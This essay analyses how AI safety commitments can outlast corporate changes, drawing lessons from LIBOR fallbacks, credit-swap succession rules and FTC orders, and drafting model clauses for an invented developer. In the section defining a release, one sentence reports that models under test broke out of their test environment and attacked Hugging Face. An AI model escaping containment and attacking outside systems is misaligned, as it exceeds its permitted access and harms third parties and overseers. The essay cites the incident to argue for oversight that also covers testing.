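The Financial Conduct Authority's announcement on March 5, 2021 triggered the fallbacks and fixed the spread adjustment, but contracts kept using the main dollar LIBOR rates until publication of those rates ended on June 30, 2023. Firms therefore had more than two years to prepare, and neither side of a contract could gain by arguing for a different spread during that time.

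ISDA also planned for the possibility that the replacement would fail. Bloomberg publishes the fallback rates, but under ISDA (2020), ISDA could appoint "a successor provider". If a fallback rate is itself discontinued, further fallbacks apply, according to LexBlog. J.P. Morgan's terms for credit contracts similarly refer to a list on ISDA's website or "any successor website".

### The contracts nobody could amend

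A protocol helps only if both parties can sign it. A bond may have thousands of holders, and the federal Trust Indenture Act generally bars changes to a holder's right to payment without that holder's consent. New York's legislature passed a law for such "tough legacy" contracts on March 24, 2021, and Alabama followed on April 29. But states cannot override federal statutes, which Mondaq (2022) gives as one reason for a national law, along with efficiency and uniformity.

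President Biden signed the LIBOR Act on March 15, 2022. The Act automatically replaced LIBOR with a rate selected by the Federal Reserve Board in contracts that had no fallback clause, or whose fallback clause identified neither a specific replacement nor a person to choose one. It disregarded clauses that relied on bank polls or on LIBOR itself. The Board's rate also applied if a contract named a person to choose a replacement and that person failed to do so in time. The Act also amended the Trust Indenture Act to remove the conflict and protected people who used the Board's rate from lawsuits over the switch.

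Congress left workable fallback clauses alone and supplied a replacement rate only where a contract had no such clause. This made the Act much easier to defend than a general power to rewrite private contracts.

### Trigger, fallback and adjudicator

The two systems share a design that voluntary AI pledges usually lack. The table compares them with the pledge xAI made in Seoul in 2024.

| Part | Credit default swaps | LIBOR contracts | xAI's Seoul pledge |
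|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger: what sets the rule going | A transfer of debt above a threshold | A public statement by the administrator or the authorities | None |
| Fallback: what replaces the old reference | The company or companies that took the debt | SOFR plus a fixed spread | None |
| Adjudicator: who decides | A determinations committee, or three outside experts | The regulator for the trigger; the Federal Reserve Board for rates under the Act | None |
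| If nobody acts | The contract usually stays with the original company | The Board's rate applies under the Act | SpaceX can choose the reading it prefers |

The tests rely on measurable quantities. The Ziggo committee could compare €283,000 with the value of the notes, and anyone with the published rates can check a LIBOR spread. Courts have no such figures when they ask whether one business is a "mere continuation" of another. The committee also existed before the dispute, so neither side could pick a decision-maker who favored it.

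The parties to these contracts had a financial reason to use the rules. If a contract is orphaned, the buyer loses protection and the seller keeps collecting fees for a risk that no longer exists, so at least one of them will ask for a ruling. Many firms are buyers in some contracts and sellers in others, so they can't know in advance which side a rule will help. This makes it easier for them to agree on a fair one.

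### Where AI commitments differ

Nobody has agreed on a unit for measuring responsibility for safety. A 75% test would make Microsoft the successor to Inflection if it counted engineers but not if it counted users. Shares of a company's debt add up to 100%, but two companies can each have a complete copy of the same model.

Training compute is the most promising substitute because several laws already rely on it, but developers choose which subsidiary does the training. Debt is harder to manipulate because lenders keep their own records and want to be repaid.

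Drafters would also have to choose the right way to decide which company a commitment follows. ISDA's test did not count the customers who moved to Adam & Company, which makes sense for a contract about debt. A safety rule that followed debt could end up applying to a holding company that had borrowed billions but never trained a model.

Some promises can't be divided even if drafters agree on a measure. Two successors could each pay half of a promised $50 million for safety research, but each would have to make the whole of a promise not to release a dangerous model.

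A more basic difference is that ISDA's definition doesn't bind the successor. It determines whose default counts in a contract between a buyer and a seller, who both agreed to the rule. Ziggo Bond Company owed nothing to either of them. The definition is therefore a good model for forecasting questions, where the site and its forecasters accept the rules but the company in question has no duties under them, and for a contract between an insurer and an AI customer about a third company's conduct. For a pledge, the drafter needs both a rule that identifies the new company and that company's acceptance of the promise.

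Most pledges also have no counterparty who would lose money if they lapsed. If the Seoul pledge had a 90-day look-back period, a company could reorganize quietly, wait three months and be free of it. A pledge instead needs to stay in force by default until an independent adjudicator releases the company.

The spread adjustment has no obvious equivalent either. ISDA had five years of data on the difference between LIBOR and SOFR, but if a private auditor replaced a government testing center, no published data would show how much stricter the auditor had to be to give the same protection.

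Even when both sides of a contract have money at stake, they protect only the terms they still want, which is why Microsoft and OpenAI could drop their AGI clause.

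## Wording that survives: clauses drawn from the cases

The table compares what happened to eleven texts when an organization, a policy or an interest rate changed.

| Text | What changed | How it referred to its subject | Did it still work? | Deciding feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection's White House pledge | Microsoft hired the team and licensed the technology | Company name | Only for a company that had lost its team | No rule on successors |
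| xAI's Seoul pledge | SpaceX bought xAI and renamed the business | Trade name | Doubtful | No definition and no adjudicator |
| Twitter's privacy order | Twitter merged into X Corp., which later got new parents | Legal name, plus successors and assigns | Yes | A successor clause that the FTC can enforce |
| OpenAI's memorandum with California | OpenAI's business became a PBC | Legal name of the nonprofit | Yes, so far | OpenAI cannot end it alone |
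| Microsoft and OpenAI's AGI clause | The companies renegotiated | An event that an expert panel would verify | No | The companies needed nobody else's consent |
| Manifold's question on OpenAI becoming a for-profit | OpenAI restructured | Control by "a non-profit board" | Traders disagreed | No definition of control |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Anthropic rewrote its policy | The company's own policy | No | Anthropic could amend it alone |
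| Texts naming the US AI Safety Institute | The government renamed the institute and changed its purpose | Name of the office | Yes for testing, doubtful for safety guidance | Which functions continued |
| California's SB 53 | SpaceX bought xAI | Training compute, and revenue including affiliates | Yes | Reference by function |
| Credit default swaps on Ziggo Bond Finance | The debt moved and the company ceased to exist | Whoever took on the debt | Yes under the 2014 rules, no under the 2003 rules | An exception to the time limit |
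| LIBOR contracts with ISDA's fallbacks | Publication of the rate ended | Name, with a replacement | Yes | A trigger, a fallback and an adjudicator |

A text can name a company and still work after the company is gone, as the order against Twitter does. But good wording is not enough if the people who can change the text no longer want it, as happened with Microsoft and OpenAI's AGI clause. Drafters therefore have to settle both whom the text covers and who can change it.

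Northgate AI, an invented developer with 120 people working on models, shows how the clauses fit together. It has promised the public that "Northgate AI's safety board can halt any release." Nobody can sue over that sentence, so Northgate agrees to turn it into a contract with the Office of AI Testing, an invented state agency. Courts generally enforce a contract promise only if the company received something of value in return. Adams (2013) points out in *It's Time to Get Rid of the "Successors and Assigns" Provision* that falsely stating that it did shouldn't help. The Office therefore gives Northgate time on a public supercomputer. A lawyer would have to adapt the strong versions below to local law.

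### Who makes the promise

Northgate's original sentence is the weak version of the first clause because it relies on a name and doesn't explain what counts as a release. Better wording identifies who made the promise by name and what it covers by function. Two FTC orders from 2025 do this. *Federal Trade Commission v. Match Group, Inc* (2025) lists dating sites but covers them even if they later use other trade names or web addresses. The FTC's *Decision and Order* against DoNotPay, an online legal service, covers that service and any other internet product that the company claims provides professional services.

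> *Name and function.* "Northgate" means Northgate AI, Inc., Delaware file number 7654321, under any name or legal form. "Covered Model" means any model that Northgate trains with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It also means any model above that threshold that an affiliate or successor develops with Northgate's team, and any model derived from a Covered Model. "Release" means letting anyone outside the testing team, including other Northgate staff, use a Covered Model, or publishing its weights.

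The file number would identify the company even if another company took its name, as happened with Iliad Holding. The definition of a Covered Model leaves out a large buyer's unrelated models, because few buyers would give Northgate's board a veto over everything they make.

"Release" includes internal use because a company could otherwise run a dangerous model for its own purposes. OpenAI's newer safety framework, published in May 2026, largely covers models that outsiders use, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). But even the strong clause doesn't cover tests. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a power to halt releases would not have applied to them. The promise has to mention tests if Northgate's board is to stop dangerous ones.

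The usual successor clause is "This agreement binds Northgate's successors and assigns." Adams wants drafters to delete it because it does nothing useful. It doesn't bind a buyer of assets, and none of the exceptions in successor law depends on it. Twitter's order had the advantage that an agency could enforce it.

The sentence can also fail to cover a spin-off. *Contract Rights and Spin-off Transactions* (Wolf and Feirstein, 2017) describes a 2015 Delaware decision on a settlement in which News Corporation had given up a takeover defense. The settlement did not bind the publishing business it later spun off. The paper's sample clause requires the original company to have any new company sign a substantially identical agreement before the separation. Northgate's clause applies the same idea to licenses and hiring.

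> *Successors.* A company is a successor if, within any 24 months, it obtains at least two of these: the weights of a Covered Model or a right to modify them; more than half of the staff who develop Northgate's models; and more than half of Northgate's computing capacity for training. Northgate must not sell, license or waive any right in a deal that would make a company a successor until that company has signed this agreement.

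The staff test measures the share of Northgate's team that leaves, whereas successorship in labor law depends partly on the makeup of the new employer's workforce. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, a new employer is generally a successor if operations continue and the old employer's staff make up a majority of the new employer's workforce in the relevant bargaining unit. If a large company called Meridian hired 90 of Northgate's 120 developers into a division of 1,000 people, it would take 75% of Northgate's team, but they would make up only 9% of the division.

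The clause mentions waivers because Northgate can withhold them. Microsoft paid Inflection for a waiver as well as a license, so Inflection could have asked Microsoft to take on Inflection's promises in return.

The third clause deals with affiliates. A weak version covers "Northgate and its subsidiaries", which leaves out a parent or a sister company, either of which could take over training models. The FTC's *Decision and Order* against the tax preparer H&R Block has similar wording, covering three companies, their subsidiaries, and their successors and assigns.

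> *Affiliates.* An affiliate is any company that controls Northgate, that Northgate controls, or that shares a controller with Northgate. Control means holding more than half of a company's votes, or having the power to appoint or remove most of its directors. Northgate must not sign a merger agreement until the buyer has promised that any affiliate will sign this agreement before it develops or releases a Covered Model.

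The definition of control uses votes and appointment rights because ownership can be misleading. Under a similar test in Polymarket's *Tesla and xAI merger officially announced by June 30*, a controlling interest is typically more than 50% of the equity or equivalent control through voting and governance rights. The OpenAI Foundation would not meet the equity threshold but would qualify through its voting and governance rights.

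Drafters should also check that any company they name as the parent is actually the parent. Polymarket's *Will SpaceX acquire Cursor* covers deals by SpaceX "or its parent company, Space Exploration Technologies Corp.", but that is SpaceX's own legal name.

Northgate can refuse to sign a merger agreement, but it usually can't stop its shareholders from selling their shares directly to a buyer. Any controlling shareholder should therefore sign the pledge too.

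### What the promise attaches to

If Northgate sold a model but kept its team, the buyer would meet only one of the three tests for a successor. The fourth clause covers such a sale because it applies to whoever holds the weights. "Northgate will sell its models only to responsible buyers" is too weak, because it doesn't define "responsible" and covers only the first sale.

> *Weights.* Northgate must not give anyone the weights of a Covered Model, or a copy of them, until the recipient has signed a contract with the Office. The contract must let a safety board halt the recipient's releases of the model. It must also require the recipient to get the same contract from anyone who receives the weights next. This clause does not apply to a cloud company that only stores or runs the model for Northgate.

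The FTC has tried something similar with factories and brands. *FTC Will Routinely Require Prior Approval Provisions in Merger Orders*, a law firm's memo, describes a policy for businesses that merging companies had to sell to preserve competition. The buyer had to agree that, for at least ten years, it would resell them only with the FTC's approval, so that the businesses didn't end up with an unsuitable owner. A model is harder to track than a factory because Northgate can sell a copy and keep the original. Both copies then need a board that can halt their release. No contract will help once the weights are public, so the first clause treats publication as a release.

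The fifth clause prevents the safety board from surviving in name only. "The safety board or any successor committee" is weak because a successor committee might only give advice. "Whoever holds the board's powers" also leaves a gap, because Northgate could abolish those powers, leaving nobody who holds them. The strong version specifies what happens if the powers are abolished.

> *Safety board and Office.* "Safety board" means the body at Northgate, under any name, that can halt a release without anyone else's approval. Most of its members must be neither employees nor large shareholders. Northgate must give it all test results and the staff it reasonably requests. If no such body exists, Northgate must not release a Covered Model. "The Office" means the Office of AI Testing or, if that office loses its power to test unreleased models, the public body that holds that power. If no public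 body holds it, the state's attorney general is the Office.

Part-time members with no staff may not learn about something they need to halt. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and met no pushback. Not For Private Gain, which reports the testimony, found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit had any dedicated staff to oversee the business. Under paragraph 13 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, the business must provide the resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement. The nonprofit can therefore ask for more help. Northgate's clause gives the same right directly to the safety board, so the safety board doesn't depend on another board to ask.

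The sixth clause specifies which standards the board applies. "The board will apply Northgate's Safety Policy, as published on its website" would let the company change those standards overnight. A fixed copy of the policy prevents that but can go out of date. OpenAI promises to review its main safety framework at least once a year, but in September 2026 the version in force was 17 months old and didn't reflect the company's new structure. The strong version of the clause uses the fixed copy as a minimum.

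> *Documents.* The safety board applies at least the standards in the Safety Policy of March 1, 2027, a copy of which is in Annex A. Northgate may add stricter rules at any time, but may relax or replace a rule only with the Office's written consent. If Northgate has two policies on the same risk, the stricter rule applies.

The last sentence covers a company that writes a second, weaker policy and leaves the first one online. Not For Private Gain criticizes OpenAI for this. OpenAI wrote the newer framework to comply with California's SB 53, so breaking it can lead to a penalty. But it omits some promises in the older one, such as a promise to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability in certain fields.

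### Changing the promise

The seventh clause requires notice before a change. DoNotPay has to notify the FTC within 14 days of a merger, a sale or another relevant change in its structure, but by then the deal may be impossible to undo. Older FTC wording in a collection by Law Insider required 30 days' notice before a change that would create a successor. OpenAI is to give the Delaware Department of Justice "advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance", but the department's summary sets no number of days and doesn't define "significant". California set a notice period of 21 days for four listed events. Paragraph 11 also requires advance notice to the state of material changes to the safety committee's authority, but it sets no minimum period.

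> *Notice.* Northgate must notify the Office at least 45 days before it changes its legal form, signs a merger agreement, creates a successor, transfers the weights of a Covered Model or reduces the safety board's powers. The notice must include the draft documents, and the Office must keep it confidential. The Office may ask a court to stop a change that would breach this agreement. Northgate must give every company involved a copy of this agreement and obtain a signed receipt before the change takes effect.

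The receipt comes from the FTC's order against DoNotPay, which requires the company to give a copy of the order to any business that results from a change in its structure and to get a signed acknowledgment within 30 days. A buyer that signed for a copy can't later deny knowing about the promise, and that knowledge mattered to the Supreme Court in *Golden State Bottling*.

Even with all these clauses, Northgate could divide itself into parts too small to qualify. Three new companies might each take 40 of its 120 developers and a third of its computing capacity. None would take more than half of anything, so none would be a successor, and if no shareholder had control, they might not be affiliates either. An anti-avoidance clause is stronger if it applies based on a reorganization's effect, because under a clause like "Northgate will not try to evade this agreement", the Office has to prove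 a motive.

> *Avoidance.* Steps within 24 months of one another count as one deal if together they move most of Northgate's work on large models outside the safety board's power. Northgate's reasons do not matter. Northgate must not complete such a deal without the Office's consent. It may ask the panel in advance whether this clause covers a plan, and the panel must answer within 20 days.

An advance ruling lets Northgate go ahead with a harmless plan without waiting to see whether anybody objects.

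The ninth clause controls amendment. The weak version, found in the Seoul pledge, requires only a public explanation. Requiring the Office's consent is much better, but an agency can reverse its position. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its own 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, because of President Trump's policy on AI (Mondaq, 2025). The strong version therefore lets outsiders challenge amendments that the Office and Northgate agree on.

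> *Amendment.* Only Northgate and the Office together may change or end this agreement, and they must do so in writing. At least 60 days before a change takes effect, they must publish the new text, a copy with the changes marked, and their reasons. During that time, any of the three charities in Annex B may ask the panel to reject a change that would defeat the agreement's purpose.

### Who decides a dispute

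"The parties will resolve disputes in good faith" is the weak version of the last clause, because the parties don't choose an adjudicator until they are already in dispute. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell meat grown from cultured cells at an affordable price. Near the end of 2021, the meanings of "regularly" and "restaurant" were still unclear, and the bettors needed an arbiter to settle it.

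Different adjudicators can also rule differently on the same facts. Traders on Polymarket and Kalshi had bet on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at the 2026 Super Bowl, and she danced on stage. Polymarket ruled that she had performed, while Kalshi in effect gave refunds, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026).

> *Disputes.* A panel of three decides disputes. Northgate and the Office each appoint one member when they sign, and those two appoint the third. If a seat is empty for 14 days, the arbitration body in Annex C fills it. The panel must publish its decision and reasons within 30 days of a complaint. Until then, Northgate must not make the disputed release or complete the disputed deal, unless the third member finds the complaint groundless.

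The panel's members serve from the start, and the clause provides for replacing them. The exception for groundless complaints keeps the Office from delaying a model for a month merely by objecting.

### A matching forecasting question

A forecaster may want to know whether Northgate's promise will last. "Will Northgate announce that its safety board keeps its veto?" would be a poor question, because it depends on what the company chooses to announce. A Metaculus checklist warns against questions that depend on somebody using particular words, since people under pressure tend to choose vague ones. A better version asks about the power itself:

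> *Will a safety board at Northgate be able to halt any model release on December 31, 2028?* "Northgate" means the company with Delaware file number 7654321, under any name or legal form. If another company has bought or licensed Northgate's models and hired more than half of its developers, according to either company or major news organizations, "Northgate" means that company instead. The answer is Yes if public evidence from 2028 shows that a body at the company, under any name, can halt the release of any frontier model without anyone else's approval. Official filings take priority over company statements, and company statements over news reports. The answer is No if no such evidence is public by January 31, 2029, or if Northgate has ceased to exist and no other company qualifies.

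The most important addition is a test for which entity counts as the successor. Kalshi's *TAKEOVERACQ*, a standard contract on corporate takeovers, follows "the successor entity" after a name change, merger or reorganization, but doesn't define the term. Kalshi's *IPOEVENTCONFIRM*, on stock listings, tracks a company through new names that represent "the same underlying business entity". That wording works well for a renaming, but traders couldn't use it to determine which company to follow after a deal like Inflection's.

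### Six changes at Northgate

The table applies the pledge and the question to six separate events. In the first five, the safety board is assumed to keep its power at Northgate.

| Event | The original one-sentence pledge | The clause that applies, and its effect | The forecasting question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate renames itself Arden SI | A literal reader might doubt it | Name and function: nothing changes | Same company, so Yes |
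| Northgate converts into an LLC run by managers | Doubtful if the LLC has no boards | Safety board: some body must hold the power, or the LLC cannot release models | Yes only if the LLC publishes evidence of the power |
| Meridian buys Northgate in a reverse triangular merger | Covers Northgate but not Meridian | Notice and affiliates: the Office has 45 days' warning, and Meridian promises that affiliates will sign | Same company, so Yes |
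| Meridian licenses the models and hires 90 developers | Stays with a company that has lost its team | Successors: Meridian must sign before it gets the license | Follows Meridian, so No unless Meridian has such a board |
| Northgate sells its best model to Corvid and keeps its team | Does not cover Corvid | Weights: Corvid must sign a contract with the Office first | Stays with Northgate, so Yes whatever Corvid does |
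| Northgate changes its bylaws so that the board can only advise | Northgate breaks its word, but nobody can sue | Safety board: Northgate cannot release models until some body can halt them | No, if the public evidence shows the change |

The conversion is harmless under the pledge but could mislead forecasters, because an LLC's internal rules are usually private. If Northgate published nothing about them in 2028, the question would resolve No even though the board still had its veto. The sale to Corvid causes the opposite problem, because the question would still resolve Yes even if Corvid never signs and nobody can halt its releases. An author who cares mainly about that model should ask about "whoever holds its weights".

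Neither text covers a hiring campaign that involves no deal. If Meridian simply offered 90 developers better jobs, it would meet only one of the three tests for a successor, and Northgate would have no license or waiver to withhold. Northgate couldn't always stop its staff from leaving either, since California, for example, refuses to enforce most noncompete agreements. The question would also stay with Northgate. Only a law that applies to Meridian directly, such as SB 53, could govern the team's new work, but SB 53 would not require a board with a veto.

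The default matters most when Northgate strips the board of its veto. Northgate could argue that its new bylaws validly removed the veto, although the Office may punish it for breaching the agreement. The strong clause makes that argument useless, because Northgate may not release anything without a board that can halt releases.

### Why a question and a pledge need different defaults

Outsiders must be able to check a forecasting question's answer. Forecasters cannot inspect Northgate's private records and want their scores soon after the deadline, so this question resolves No if nobody has published evidence by January 31, 2029, that the board kept its power. The forecast should be lower than the chance that the board keeps its power, by an amount a reader can estimate. If that chance is 80%, and a company with such a board would publish evidence 90% of the time, forecasters should answer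 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%.

The same default would ruin the pledge, because if the board's power lapsed whenever public evidence was missing, Northgate could end that power by staying silent. The pledge needs to continue until Northgate shows the panel that it should end, and the panel can examine confidential documents to decide.

If Meridian takes over Northgate's work, forecasters can ask questions about Meridian's board the next day without Meridian's permission. But the pledge binds Meridian only if Meridian signs it or a law makes Meridian liable, and it's useful only if Meridian can carry it out. Several of the pledge's clauses therefore require Northgate to get the other company's signature while Northgate still has something that company wants.

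The two texts can also treat announcements differently. Kalshi's takeover contract resolves on public announcements that the shareholders have approved a deal and that its conditions are met, which gives traders a clear result at a definite time. The result is still Yes if the deal collapses after the contract expires. A pledge that ended on the announcement of a merger would free Northgate even if the merger never happened.

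Question writers also have less freedom to leave details for later. *Systematizing Epistemics*, an online discussion of rules for forecasts, contrasts writing the details in advance with stating principles and a procedure for deciding the details as needed. Northgate can use the second approach for its avoidance clause because it can ask the panel before it acts. Forecasters have already committed themselves by the time a ruling arrives, so they need more of the details at the start. Some flexibility about evidence still helps them. Kalshi can name a new source if the original becomes unreliable, and Metaculus assumes that a question is about the true answer, not what one source reports, unless the question writer stresses otherwise.

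### Objections to broad clauses

Buyers could complain that broad successor clauses hold them to promises they never made. Northgate's clauses mostly avoid this, because they restrict what Northgate may do and bind a buyer only when it signs. But they can still make it harder to rescue a failing company. The U.S. Supreme Court raised the same concern in *National Labor Relations Board v. Burns International Security Services, Inc.* (1972), the case about guards at an aircraft plant. It reasoned that someone might take over a failing business only if they could reorganize it, and that forcing the old union contract on them could "discourage and inhibit the transfer of capital".

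If Northgate were failing and owed its creditors $350 million, Meridian might offer $400 million for the business without the pledge but only $320 million with it. The pledge would cost the creditors $30 million. If Meridian withdrew, a bankruptcy court might sell the weights to the highest bidder, possibly free of the pledge. The Office should therefore be able to approve a rescue within days and waive everything except a board's power to halt releases. Meridian could change Northgate's staff, products and management as it liked. It might still pay less, but a company short of money is under pressure to release its models early, so a promise that disappears whenever money runs short gives the public little protection.

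The Court also noted that a union may accept terms from a small or failing employer that it would refuse from a large, successful one. Similarly, five part-time board members might be enough to review Northgate's two models a year but not Meridian's twenty. A successor may need to provide more than the original company promised, which is another reason to have it negotiate and sign its own agreement.

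Tests based on function invite disputes. Northgate and the Office could argue about who counts as a developer or whether a license gives Meridian the right to "modify" a model. A list of job titles in an annex would settle many such cases. Vague words also cause disputes, but later, when more money is at stake. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI hasn't publicly explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision, so outsiders don't know what the committee may approve in practice. Numbers are better where Northgate can't easily manipulate them, and the panel can decide the remaining cases. This takes more work than a simple reference by name and would be excessive for a promise to publish an annual blog post.

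Companies can also capture adjudicators. Northgate might appoint a friendly panel member, or hint to the third member that a well-paid job awaits. Fixed terms, published reasons and a two-year ban on working for either side afterward would help. The default also helps, because Northgate needs a written decision in its favor before it can proceed, and a biased decision is easier to criticize than silence. These precautions won't stop a government that appoints loyalists to the Office and pressures the arbitration body. The charities could object publicly, but their objections would go to the same panel.

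Northgate may refuse to sign all ten clauses. It could reasonably worry that a rival with no such agreement would move faster, which was part of Anthropic's case for dropping its promise to pause. The Office should then give up breadth before the parts that make the promise last. It could accept a higher compute threshold, a shorter notice period or no avoidance clause. It should try to keep the rule against releases without a working safety board, the signature before any transfer, and the need for outside consent to amendments. A narrower promise on those terms is probably more useful than a broad one that Northgate can rewrite next year. Large customers and investors can ask for the same terms, and a legislature can require them.

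Some commitments ought to end with the body that made them. A promise to consult a particular professor shouldn't pass to that professor's successor. If Northgate stopped developing models and deleted its weights, its board would have no development left to halt. A new law might also give a regulator the same power over every developer, and Northgate would then have to satisfy two bodies for no clear benefit. The agreement should list these events and let the panel confirm that one has occurred.

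Northgate's agreement could also have an end date. The FTC's order against DoNotPay ends after 20 years, but a new government lawsuit alleging a violation generally restarts the period. Northgate's agreement could last ten years, with a similar extension for a breach. The company would know when to expect its obligations to end, and selling itself in the ninth year wouldn't bring that date forward.
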